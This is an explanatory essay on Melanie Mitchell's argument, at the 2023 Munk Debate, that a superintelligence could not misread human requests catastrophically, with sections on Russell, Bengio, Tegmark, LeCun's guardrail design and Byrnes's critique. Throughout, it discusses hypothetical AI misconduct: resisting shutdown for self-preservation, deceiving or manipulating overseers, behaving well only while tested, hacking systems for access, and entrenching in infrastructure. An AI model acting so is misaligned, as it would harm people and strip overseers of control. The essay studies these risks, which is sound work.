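# The misunderstanding objection at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI and existential risk

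## The debate, its speakers and the scenario in dispute

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four AI researchers debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. One of Mitchell's arguments was that a machine smarter than people in every respect could not misread a human request so badly as to destroy humanity. LeCun and Mitchell won by increasing their share of the audience vote by three points, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

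Peter Munk, the founder of the mining company Barrick Gold, and Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated the 2023 debate, started the Munk Debates in 2008. The series stages a debate in Toronto about twice a year. It is a programme of the Aurea Foundation, a Canadian charitable foundation, and is funded by members' donations and the Munk family, according to Munk Debates' *About Us*. Mitchell had argued on a similar question for the series before the 2023 debate, which sold out a concert hall. In February 2021 she faced the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast, where Russell defended the claim that "the quest for true AI" was one of the great existential risks of the time, according to Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

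### The speakers and the moment

Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data and is the technique behind ChatGPT and most other recent AI. By June 2023 the three had split over where their field was heading. LeCun described the split in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian outlet for which Griffiths questioned all four speakers before they went on stage. LeCun said that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" a few months earlier. By his account, Hinton had thought human-level machines were 50 or 100 years away but now thought it was more like 20, and had begun to warn the public, though LeCun did not share his alarm.

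Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He told Griffiths that recent advances had changed his mind about the danger of superhuman AI. In his view, these were hardly scientific advances, because they came from more computing power and more data. He thought the systems still lacked some ingredients, and that researchers might need a few years or a few decades to find them.

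His partner, Tegmark, was a cosmologist at MIT who had moved into machine learning research and had written *Life 3.0*, a book about a future with advanced AI. He was also president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" that spring. Munk Debates' event listing, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described him as having led that letter with Elon Musk.

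On the con side, LeCun was vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He was known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which let computers recognise images. Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, where she studied how people and machines form abstractions and analogies. Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* was widely read, and she had begun checking the more startling press stories about AI. In one, GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) and lied to him about why it needed help. Mitchell told Griffiths that GPT-4 could not access the web, and that a person had typed everything in and had also suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual labour.

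Such stories found an audience because the technology was new to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Both are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then converse, translate and write computer code. Tegmark said that just three years earlier most AI researchers had thought such a command of language was decades away. More than a thousand people signed the pause letter, which called for a moratorium on this kind of work. A shorter statement followed, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Its signatories included Hinton and Bengio, but also Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who ran companies that were building these systems. Tegmark found this extremely encouraging. Mitchell was less impressed, and told Griffiths that it is "great marketing" for a company to say its product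 could destroy humanity.

### What the motion claims

Griffiths took his definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, it covers both the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. Griffiths told Mitchell beforehand that the organisers had set this high bar on purpose. The speakers discussed a disaster that kills one percent of humanity, some 80 million people, as a case that would be catastrophic but might not meet the definition. The definition also includes futures in which nobody dies. Bengio pointed out on stage that humanity could permanently lose control over its own destiny, and that this would count too.

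The motion sets neither a date nor a probability, and the speakers chose their own. Karl von Wendt, who openly sympathizes with the pro side, tabulated their positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). By his account, Tegmark put the probability above ten percent, LeCun thought it was about as low as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Mitchell thought it was negligible. Von Wendt at first attributed a figure of 10 to 50 percent to Bengio. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not existential risk, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

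Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a system that outperforms people at essentially every intellectual task. On stage, Tegmark listed tasks ranging from scientific research to persuading people, hiring them and founding companies, and added that such a system could improve itself. Mitchell complained that people use the word without a clear idea of what it means. Her complaint has some force, because "every intellectual task" may or may not include good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing. A superintelligent machine with a foolish goal is close to a contradiction in terms if the phrase includes such judgement, but involves no contradiction if it covers only skill at reaching a goal.

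### How a harmless request could end in catastrophe

Griffiths asked Bengio why a machine would harm anybody when machines bear no grudges, a question most newcomers ask. The usual answer is a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous. A factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It improves the production line, then buys up steel, then turns farmland and cities into mines and factories, because more paperclips are always possible. When the owner tries to switch it off, the machine stops him, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. Everyone dies, although the machine never felt any hostility and followed the owner's request literally.

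Bengio explained the off-switch step to Griffiths. He said that almost any goal makes self-preservation useful, because whoever wants to achieve something has to survive until then. Self-preservation easily leads to controlling the surroundings, including people, whom the machine may need to please or fool. The argument also applies to goals other than making paperclips. In the version Mitchell discussed on stage, a machine asked to fix climate change causes human extinction.

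The factory scenario illustrates a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The owner wanted a profitable quantity of paperclips and also wanted the world to survive so that he could sell them, but he mentioned only the paperclips. Bengio thinks this gap is very hard to close because what people write down will differ from what they meant, and a powerful system can amplify the difference.

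The story also depends on a premise about intelligence, since it is natural to object that a machine clever enough to outwit all of humanity would have better things to do than make paperclips. The premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Von Wendt defended it in the comments under his post: "Intelligence tells you what to do, not what to want." None of the four speakers used the term, but he interprets much of their disagreement as being about the thesis. One commenter, who thought the thesis almost certainly right, observed that it concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a dangerous one. A person can therefore accept the thesis and still vote against the motion.

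In the paperclip story, the machine's goal is whatever its owner asked for. Real systems are more complicated, because people shape them at two different times. Engineers build a system using a training objective, a measure that scores the system's outputs. An automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the first objective is to predict the next word of a text. A further round of training then teaches it to answer questions in ways that people like. An instruction comes later, when a user tells the finished system in words what to do. By then training has already given the system its dispositions, and its response to the instruction depends on them.

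Things can go wrong at either point. A finished system may misunderstand the user, or it may understand the user correctly and still behave badly because the training objective rewarded something nobody wanted. Social media offers a modest example of the second failure. Tegmark complained to Griffiths that AI had learned to manipulate people into clicking more. If the objective rewards clicks and manipulation brings clicks, training will favour manipulation even if no engineer asked for it, and a better grasp of English would not prevent this.

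### Tegmark's three routes and the place of the objection

Tegmark told Griffiths that there are "three basic ways in which we could get wiped out by AI," and presented the same three in his opening statement.

The first is the misaligned goal, in which a system relentlessly pursues an aim that turns out not to fit with human aims, and people die as a side effect. Tegmark compared this to humans driving species extinct by cutting down rainforest to make money, when the animals happened to live there.

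The second risk is malicious use. Even if engineers solved alignment in the narrow sense, so that an AI always obeyed its owner, some owners would want to kill people. Tegmark was thinking of what a mass shooter might ask a superintelligent AI to do. In that case, he said, the human is the unaligned one.

Tegmark called the third route the most obvious and the least discussed. A superhuman AI is by definition better than people at every job, including making decisions. Companies that keep human chief executives therefore lose to those that do not, armies with human generals lose to armies with artificial ones, and the same goes for governments. This requires no misuse or mistakes. People gradually hand over control through decisions that each seem sensible, until they are no longer in charge or needed. Tegmark thought this could easily end badly for them.

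Mitchell aims her misunderstanding objection at the first of these. She argues that a superintelligent system would understand what people mean when they ask for something, including what they leave unsaid, so it would not cause a catastrophe by misreading a request.

The misunderstanding objection does not apply to malicious use, because Tegmark feared an AI that understands a murderer perfectly. It does not apply to competition either, because that scenario does not involve a misunderstood request. Mitchell had separate answers to both. Before the debate, she told Griffiths that the bad actor scenario was the only plausible one, but that she did not believe in it either, because a society with many layers of institutions and technology is hard to destroy.

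The objection directly answers the misaligned-goal route when the bad goal comes from an instruction that the machine misunderstood, as in the usual telling of the paperclip story. If the bad goal comes from the training objective, Mitchell must also assume that a machine which understands what people want will act on it.

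## Mitchell's argument, step by step

Mitchell gave the last of the four opening statements. She accepted that AI carries risks, but said that fears of human extinction were speculative and that no scientific evidence supported them. She then discussed three extinction scenarios. In one, a malevolent superintelligence turns on humanity, and in another, a genocidal group uses AI as a weapon. The misunderstanding objection was her answer to the remaining scenario, in which a well-meaning AI misunderstands what it was asked to do.

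Mitchell's example was a machine that people ask to fix climate change and that does so by wiping them out. According to Video Highlight's summary, she called this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", the mistake of thinking that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects and still lack common sense. Common sense, as she used the term, includes understanding what people ask for and why, and people who want the climate fixed also want to avoid extinction. She said that intelligence involves insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions, and that it makes no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI that lacks such basic parts of intelligence.

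Mitchell's argument depends on that brief remark about autonomy. Without it, an opponent could agree that the climate machine is too dumb to count as a superintelligence but point out that it still kills everyone. Mitchell therefore has separate arguments for machines that understand what people mean and for machines that do not.

### The premises

Mitchell's argument about a superintelligent machine runs as follows. She did not state the italicized step, but her conclusion depends on it.

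1. A superintelligence is smarter than people in all respects.
2. Being smarter in all respects includes having common sense about requests and the reasons behind them.
3. Anyone with common sense knows that a person who asks for climate change to be fixed does not want everybody dead.
4. So a superintelligence would know that the request excludes killing everybody.
5. *What a superintelligence knows about a request will govern what it does.*
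6. So a superintelligence would not kill everybody in response to the request.

For a machine without this understanding, the argument continues, again with the unstated steps in italics:

7. A machine that lacks common sense about requests is not a superintelligence.
8. It makes no sense to give such a machine unchecked autonomy and resources.
9. *People will therefore withhold them, and the machine cannot get them in any other way.*
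10. *Without them, the machine cannot destroy humanity.*
11. So this machine would not destroy humanity either.

Mitchell's opponents will find it hard to reject the opening premises, because Bostrom, the best-known writer on their side, more or less supplied them. As Mitchell noted in her 2019 op-ed *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". A machine with more general wisdom than anyone alive would almost certainly know that people want to survive.

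### The climate machine, with and without understanding

Mitchell had also discussed the climate example in that op-ed, where she took it from Stuart Russell. In his more exact version, a climate control system has the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero."

Suppose this system outperforms people at everything. It considers ways to reduce carbon dioxide, which might include building nuclear plants, replanting forests, capturing the gas from the air and killing everyone who burns fuel. It knows that people made the request because they want to keep living on a planet with a bearable climate. They never said so, but a human engineer would understand this without being told, and the machine is by assumption a better judge of such things than any engineer. It therefore rejects the option of killing people.

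This last step depends on the unstated premise that a machine that knows what people want will do it. The machine will reject the killing if it chooses between plans by what people wanted. But it might choose by the carbon dioxide reading instead, because its training rewarded a lower reading. It would then still know what people wanted, but would mainly use that knowledge to predict that they will resist. The first four premises don't establish which way the machine chooses.

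Suppose the system has mastered atmospheric chemistry but doesn't understand why people care about the atmosphere. It may well propose human extinction, but an engineer would read the proposal and go back to working on the program. For people to die, the system would also need unchecked control over power stations, laboratories or a great deal of money. Mitchell argues that giving it such control would be senseless.

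Mitchell's argument does rule out the literal-minded genius common in popular accounts of AI risk, a machine that can outwit every government on Earth but does not understand that the person who asked it for paperclips wants to stay alive. Russell's word "believes" suggests such a machine, because it implies that the AI in the climate story has made an honest mistake about what its makers wanted. Mitchell is right that a machine smarter than people in all respects would not make that mistake. Anyone who still wants to defend the climate story has to change it to explain either why a machine that understands the request would act against it, or how a machine that does not understand the request came to have so much power.

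### Will people withhold autonomy?

Mitchell's remark about autonomy is good advice, and Bengio and Tegmark would surely agree with it. But to show that humanity is safe from a powerful machine without common sense, she must also predict that people will follow the advice.

People can keep control from a machine that lacks common sense only if they notice the lack, and Mitchell's own work suggests that they may not. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she explained that AI systems are prone to "shortcut learning". They pick up statistical patterns in their training data that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons, then fail in unexpected ways when the situation changes. She also complained that researchers name their tests after the skills they hope to measure. Machines had outscored humans on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", which led to headlines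 about computers reading better than people, although the tests covered only very limited versions of those skills. In 2023 she told The Hub that people can hardly help seeing a system that talks to them as a thinking being. A company could therefore sincerely believe that a machine had common sense and hand it control.

Mitchell's forecast also depends on people wanting to hold back. Tegmark told Griffiths that many thinkers had long advised against connecting powerful AI systems to the internet, teaching them to write code or teaching them to manipulate people. By 2023, he said, companies under commercial pressure had done all three. This shows companies ignoring the kind of advice Mitchell was giving, though it does not amount to unchecked autonomy. Bengio thought it almost certain that, once powerful AI was easy to get, some people would instruct it in ways that could lead to catastrophe,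 out of malice or a "misguided understanding of AI". Mitchell's forecast holds only if everyone with access to a dangerous machine is sensible, or somebody else stops those who are not. She expected governments to help. She told Griffiths that she was very optimistic about their efforts to regulate AI, but added that companies were asking for regulation in public while sometimes lobbying against it.

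The remaining possibility is that the machine takes access nobody gave it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions whether withholding access would restrain a superintelligence, since it could break into the systems it needed. The paper also questions whether switching the machine off would work. A superintelligence might have embedded itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that a shutdown would disrupt society, and it would have prepared for the attempt.

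Mitchell can answer that her advice about autonomy concerns machines that are *not* superintelligent, and that a machine able to foresee what its keepers will do must understand them rather well. Such a machine would fall under the other part of her argument, where understanding is supposed to keep it safe. This answer holds for a machine that persuades people to release it, but it is weaker for one that breaks into computers, because a machine can be skilled with software without understanding why people want a stable climate. Her two cases cover every machine only if common sense is either present or absent. A machine could have enough common sense to get past people most of the time and still have gaps that get them killed.

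At a Santa Fe Institute workshop that Mitchell opened in March 2021, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had set out in more detail what withholding autonomy might involve. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarise his proposal as a division of labour in which the AI system suggests solutions and people evaluate them and pick one. Under this arrangement, the person who read the climate machine's plan to kill everyone would reject it. Dennett wanted the arrangement because he thought that artificial agents would have reasons to deceive people and to secure their own autonomy. He also saw that it could fail, because people find it almost irresistible to attribute purposes to anything that seems to act, and so may defer too much to the machine whose proposals they are judging. He was recommending a precaution that people would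 have to keep up deliberately, and did not claim that they could be relied on to do so.

### The 2021 debate with Russell

Mitchell had already made the argument to Russell in a Munk Debates podcast episode, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks* (3 February 2021). Alex Flint, an independent AI alignment researcher, discussed their exchange in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* (2021). According to Flint, a significant part of it was about what the word "intelligence" means.

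Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She imagined a general-purpose AI that uses up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task someone gave it. Such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so she thought it was a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman.

Russell replied that a powerful AI system could plausibly pursue goals that help people or goals that harm them, which is the orthogonality thesis. He added that it seems very difficult to define "good" in a single objective function, a formula that scores outcomes and that the system tries to maximize. In his climate example, the formula includes carbon dioxide but omits people. An engineer could add a term for keeping everyone alive, but the system might then keep them alive but sedated to cut emissions from driving.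 The engineer would have to add freedom, then friendship, and would never be sure that the list was complete.

Russell's machine correctly applies a formula that is wrong. Mitchell was talking about a machine that hears and interprets a request, so his reply bears on her argument only if she also has a view about where a machine's goals come from, which she does. In the 2019 op-ed, she argued that objectives would not be easy to "insert" into a generally intelligent machine, because they would develop together with the rest of its intelligence as it became part of human society and culture. If she is right, an engineer could not simply give a bad formula to a machine that was already intelligent. She and Russell would disagree about how minds work even if they used the word "intelligent" in the same way.

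Flint, however, thought they were mostly talking about different things. In his view, Russell used "intelligent" for systems that can flexibly influence the future in the service of many goals, while Mitchell used it for something like "friendly aliveness", the quality that makes a person or an animal helpful to be around. He thought her usage might even be closer to ordinary English. People might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it pursues a short-sighted and rigid goal very effectively, even though they would call it powerful. A dog or a horse has little influence over the future, but "intelligent" seems to suit the way it responds to a person. Flint wished that the two had noticed the difference and debated whether machines with Russell's kind of intelligence but not Mitchell's would be an existential risk.

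That question would have made for a better debate, but Flint attributes more to Mitchell than her argument requires. She claims that a superintelligence would *understand* people, which it could do without being friendly to them, just as a fraudster can understand his victims. Friendliness was not part of the tentative view of intelligence she outlined at the Santa Fe workshop. According to Millhouse and colleagues, she said that intelligence involves a model of oneself and one's surroundings that generates predictions. She closely linked it to an ability to affect the world, for instance by changing what other people think, and considered applying lessons from one situation to similar ones central to it. A machine could do all of this while aiming only for a lower carbon dioxide reading.

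The experts at that workshop did not agree on the meaning of "intelligence" either. Dennett reserved the word for the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do", which he distinguished from the competence of insect larvae, which carry out tasks without understanding their purpose. David Krakauer, the institute's president, was more willing to call a system intelligent if it was competent in one narrow domain. A chess program would be intelligent by Krakauer's definition and probably not by Dennett's, but the choice of definition would not change the moves it plays.

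### The argument without the word "intelligent"

Replacing "smart" and "intelligent" with "able to achieve a wide range of goals" shows how much the argument depends on those words. A superintelligence is then a machine that is better than people at achieving almost any goal it might have.

Mitchell's claim that this machine would understand people still holds, and it no longer depends on a definition. Most large goals involve people. To rebuild the world's energy supply, the climate machine would have to negotiate with governments, hire contractors and deal with protesters, and it would do all of this badly if it did not know what they wanted. It would certainly know that people objected to dying, if only because they would try to stop it from killing them.

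The step from knowledge to action fails because we cannot infer which goal a machine has from its ability to achieve many goals. The original wording made the step look easier than it is, because people are reluctant to call someone who ruins the world for the sake of paperclips intelligent, but not to call him effective. A commenter under Flint's post saw a similar gap. The commenter wrote that a capable AI might well be able to tell what people say from what they mean, but that Mitchell seems to assume it would also check its own core programming for such mismatches and fix them. It might not, just as a person can discover that their goals differ from the ones their parents wanted them to have and still keep them.

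The change of wording also affects the argument about machines that lack common sense. Such a machine will be worse at goals that involve people, and to that extent less dangerous, but it may still write excellent software and design new molecules. Saying that it is not a superintelligence no longer helps the argument, because the label doesn't change what the machine can do. The forecast that people will withhold autonomy also becomes harder to believe, since businesses would want to let a machine that can achieve a wide range of goals run unattended.

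In its strict form, the misunderstanding objection applies only to machines that misread what people want. It does rule out the simplest version of the paperclip story. But the motion covers any way AI could cause extinction. To rule out a machine that understands people and harms them anyway, Mitchell needs a reason to think that a capable machine would also have decent goals.

### Earlier versions, and the reason they supply

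The AI researcher Richard Loosemore used the label "fallacy of dumb superintelligence" in the early 2010s against similar scenarios. The idea behind it is common among sceptics. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of their arguments, includes the objection that an AI as capable as the worriers claim will not make dumb mistakes. Another survey, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), quotes a sceptic who calls it "utterly preposterous" that AI might fail to understand humans, because translation software will always let the two communicate. That version is weaker than Mitchell's, because a translator can convey a request perfectly to someone who has no intention of carrying it out. The 2023 survey also notes that an advanced system with a good model of human behaviour could probably deceive people without their noticing, so the understanding that sceptics count on could also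 be used to do harm.

Mitchell's 2019 op-ed gives the reason missing from this argument. In it she described human intelligence as a strongly integrated system whose parts, including emotions, desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy, cannot easily be separated. She expected the same of any machine with general intelligence. Its pursuit of its objectives would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that she believed general intelligence requires. If she is right, nobody could build the climate machine that understands everything and cares only about carbon dioxide, because whatever gave it that understanding would also have given it values.

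Mitchell borrowed an illustration from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Human neurons carry out complex calculations, but people can't draw on those calculations to add up a grocery bill. Similarly, a thinking machine might have no access to the fast arithmetic of its circuits. Mitchell used this against the assumption that a superintelligence would combine human understanding with the speed and precision of a computer, without any human limitations. She acknowledged, "I can't prove it, but I believe that general intelligence can't be isolated" from such apparent shortcomings.

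Mitchell's evidence comes mostly from research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on having a body and interacting with the world. She cited findings that the brain structures behind thought are richly linked to those that control sensation and movement, and that people understand many abstract concepts through physical ones. From this she concluded in 2021 that nothing known in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separable from emotions and cultural biases. But the research is about humans, who evolved under conditions that engineers do not have to reproduce. Mitchell thought it too hasty to treat the human mixture of motives and biases as a quirk of our species, but it would be just as hasty to conclude that every capable machine must share it.

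Desires, selfhood and a strong sense of autonomy also do not obviously make a machine safer to live with. Humans have these traits along with common sense and social judgement, they grew up in human society, and they understand one another well, yet some of them have organised genocides. Mitchell herself responded to the possibility of a genocidal group in her opening statement. If common sense and social judgement do not reliably restrain people, she needs a further reason to expect them to restrain a machine.

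Mitchell often pointed out that computers beat grandmasters at chess while young children beat computers at common sense. She took this as a sign that machines were nowhere near general intelligence. But the example also weakens her argument here, because it shows that a machine can be superhuman at something without having a child's common sense. Much of the dispute over the climate machine is about whether a system could become superhuman at chemistry, programming and strategy before it needed anything like human values.

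### Does the objection depend on superintelligence being remote?

Mitchell also thought nobody would build such a machine for a very long time. In 2019 she put general AI "many decades, if not centuries" away. Before the Toronto debate she told Griffiths that current systems had no agency and no desires, and that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. On stage she dismissed the idea that the extinction scenarios could happen in the foreseeable future. *Munk Debate on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes her central view to be that superhuman AI is far off, and quotes her warning against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI".

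The claim that a superintelligence would understand people does not depend on Mitchell's timescale. If true, it applies to a machine built next year as much as to one built in 2500, so a listener who expected superintelligence within the decade could consistently accept it. The forecast about autonomy, however, does depend on her timescale. While machines are weak and need people for everything, withholding power from them takes little effort, and a century would give governments time to make rules and learn from accidents. If capable machines arrived within a few years, people would have to get the rules and limits right quickly, under pressure from competitors.

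Both views also come from the belief that intelligence is an integrated whole. If general intelligence requires a body, emotions and a social life, it is very hard to build and will probably come with common sense. Evidence that engineers could produce general abilities without those things would therefore weaken both Mitchell's timescale and her reason for trusting a superintelligence.

The claim that superhuman AI is far off has limited force against the motion, because the motion sets no date. Bengio told Griffiths that he would worry even if it was 20 years off, because preparing for it would take time. He asked Griffiths to think of how many decades people had needed "to do not much against climate change".

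## LeCun's different case: safe goals will be engineered

LeCun argued on the same side as Mitchell but did not rely on a machine's understanding. He expected engineers to give machines safe goals. He told The Hub that AI safety is "just another engineering problem." In his view, asking in 2023 how human-level AI could be safe was like asking the same about turbojets in 1930, because nobody had invented the architecture yet. Engineers later put enormous resources into making turbojets reliable, and people now fly with peace of mind.

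### Building up from weaker machines

LeCun denied that a general intelligence could emerge one day without people building it on purpose. He said they would start with systems considerably less intelligent than humans, run them in a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and switch them off if necessary. According to Video Highlight, he suggested on stage that they begin with a machine about as smart as a mouse and check that it behaved properly before building a smarter one. If a safe version proved impossible, he told Griffiths, "we're just not going to build it." As precedents, he cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people took seriously in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous.

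Tegmark had already objected in his opening statement that this step-by-step refinement may work for weaker technologies but not for something as powerful as superhuman intelligence. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because most of the world is unharmed. LeCun answered that machines will not jump from modest to superhuman intelligence overnight, which would give engineers time to correct mistakes while they are small. That is reassuring if weak machines have faults similar to those of strong ones, but some faults may appear only in strong machines. For example, a machine cleverer than its engineers could perhaps work out that they are testing it and behave well until they finish, which a machine with the mind of a mouse can't do.

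The nuclear precedents support LeCun's case less than the turbojet does. Nuclear cars never went on sale, so no company had to abandon a profitable product, and the danger of putting reactors in traffic was easy to see. LeCun thought there was no incentive to build dangerous machines because people would not want them. On malicious users, he said that well-meaning people are more numerous and better funded, and will have the more powerful AI. This answer assumes that somebody has already learned to make powerful AI safe.

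### Why a machine would not want power

LeCun also thought that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He said humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and chimpanzees did. Orangutans did not evolve that way, and he said they have no wish to dominate anybody. Even among humans, the smartest are generally not the ones who want to be leaders. Engineers could therefore build a very intelligent machine without the desire to dominate.

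This is a good answer to the malevolent superintelligence of science fiction, but it doesn't address Bengio's point that a machine may seek control merely because this helps it achieve some other goal, as the paperclip machine does.

### The objective-driven design

On stage LeCun called his proposal "objective-driven AI". He had set out the details a year earlier in a position paper. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketched a machine made of separate modules that plans its actions in a loop:

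1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, its level of "discomfort", and adds up the numbers.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, and the machine repeats the prediction and scoring until it settles on a low-cost plan.
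6. The machine carries out the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and starts over.

Robotics engineers call this method model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its model of the world and part of its cost function.

The safety of the design depends on the cost module, which has two parts. Engineers hard-wire the first, the intrinsic cost, and the machine cannot change it. LeCun wanted this restriction to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He suggested that the intrinsic cost might include equivalents of pain and hunger, curiosity, and pleasure at the joy of nearby humans. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" to the list. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

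A month after the debate, in slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) described the machine's objectives more simply. A task objective measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives are immutable terms that ensure safety. The machine looks for actions that minimise both kinds of objective together.

As an invented example, suppose the climate machine gives replanting forests a task cost of 3, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and a guardrail cost of 0. It gives killing everyone who burns fuel a task cost of 0 and a guardrail cost of 10. The totals are 3 and 10, so the machine plants trees without having to understand why people want a stable climate.

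The result depends on the guardrail's weight. In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum, IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, where s is a state of the world, each IC term on the right is a drive and each u is that drive's weight. The drives are fixed, but the configurator, another module, adjusts the weights so that the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times. If the configurator cut the guardrail's weight to a fifth, killing people would have a cost of 2 and planting trees would still have a cost of 3. An absolute prohibition would avoid this problem. In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) describes a machine that accomplishes its task "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds more like a prohibition, though he still calls the guardrails objectives.

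### Where a human request enters

The configurator would take in a request and prepare the machine's other modules for the task. LeCun called it the "most mysterious" part of his proposal, and he did not specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals. The machine has to turn "Fix climate change" into a number that falls as it gets closer to success. If that number measures only carbon dioxide, the machine's understanding of what the speaker meant will not correct it. That understanding is part of the world model, where it improves predictions without changing what counts as success.

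The machine's picture of the world could also be incomplete. The configurator directs the perception module to extract what is relevant to the task. If the module leaves out the people living downstream of a proposed dam, no guardrail can detect harm to them.

Because planning is slow, LeCun's machine also trains a faster policy to imitate its best plans. This policy then acts without planning, and so without using the world model or the cost module. It is safe only to the extent that it has copied safe plans and that new situations resemble the old ones.

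Guardrails are supposed to catch such errors, but engineers have to write them in advance and will face the difficulty Russell described, that they can never know whether the list is complete. LeCun also said on stage that he wanted future AI systems to be open, like Wikipedia. A guardrail that the machine cannot change would not stop a person with the code from building a version without it.

### Byrnes's criticism

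Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, had criticised the design before the debate. He argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost module to make a capable machine controllable or kind.

Some of the drives LeCun suggested would make matters worse. A machine that avoids hunger, and suspects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply by flattering them or bypassing them. Removing hunger from the list would not solve the problem, because curiosity creates a similar incentive and may be essential for the machine to work at all. Even a goal as useful as designing a better solar cell creates such an incentive.

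LeCun described the friendlier drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guessed at how engineers might build them. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it and install it in the cost module. Byrnes imagined the machine strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, so that they deliriously thanked it for keeping the drip on. The network might give this scene top ratings. He thought some failure of this kind was likely, though he did not claim that the machine would certainly do this.

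His technical point is that the network must score scenes unlike those people rated, and the critic must score plans unlike any the machine has tried, so both will make mistakes. The planner makes those mistakes more dangerous because it searches for the plan with the best score, and that can be a terrible plan scored well by mistake.

One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the network's mistakes less severe, but that people would then have to rate descriptions they could not easily interpret. He was also puzzled about how a fixed cost module could continue to read the descriptions correctly while the world model kept learning and changing them. Another reply was that the world model could learn very slowly, or only between versions of the system. *H-JEPA might be technically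 alignable in a modified form*, named after the world model in LeCun's design, suggests changes to the design that might meet Byrnes's objections.

LeCun seems not to have answered Byrnes directly. Byrnes published his criticism on 8 May 2023, and in June LeCun told Griffiths that he had "a potential solution, which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Moments later he said that he had a solution and therefore was not worried. Much else in the 2022 paper was equally untested, as expected in an early sketch, but Byrnes thought safety should be treated differently. He wrote that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species should first work out how to make it care about humans. He accepted that a solution probably exists. His criticism leaves LeCun's design as a possible route to safe AI but removes the grounds for LeCun's level of confidence in it.

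### Bengio's reply and the tension with Mitchell

On stage, Bengio pointed out that LeCun had been proposing solutions to the safety problem, "which means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed," as *Munk Debate on AI* quotes him. He added that what companies want can differ from what society needs, as it did with fossil fuels, so governments should intervene. LeCun's slides from the following month support Bengio's first point. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he presented his safety proposals as an answer to the question "How to solve the alignment problem?"

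LeCun could admit the problem and still oppose the motion. He thought the risk from AI would be negligible once engineers had done their work, just as passengers call flying safe even though engineers treat engine failure as a deadly threat. But passengers trust airliners because of a long record of safe flights, while LeCun had only a sketch and was counting on future work to succeed. Bengio could reasonably say that a danger is still a threat while the work needed to remove it is unfinished.

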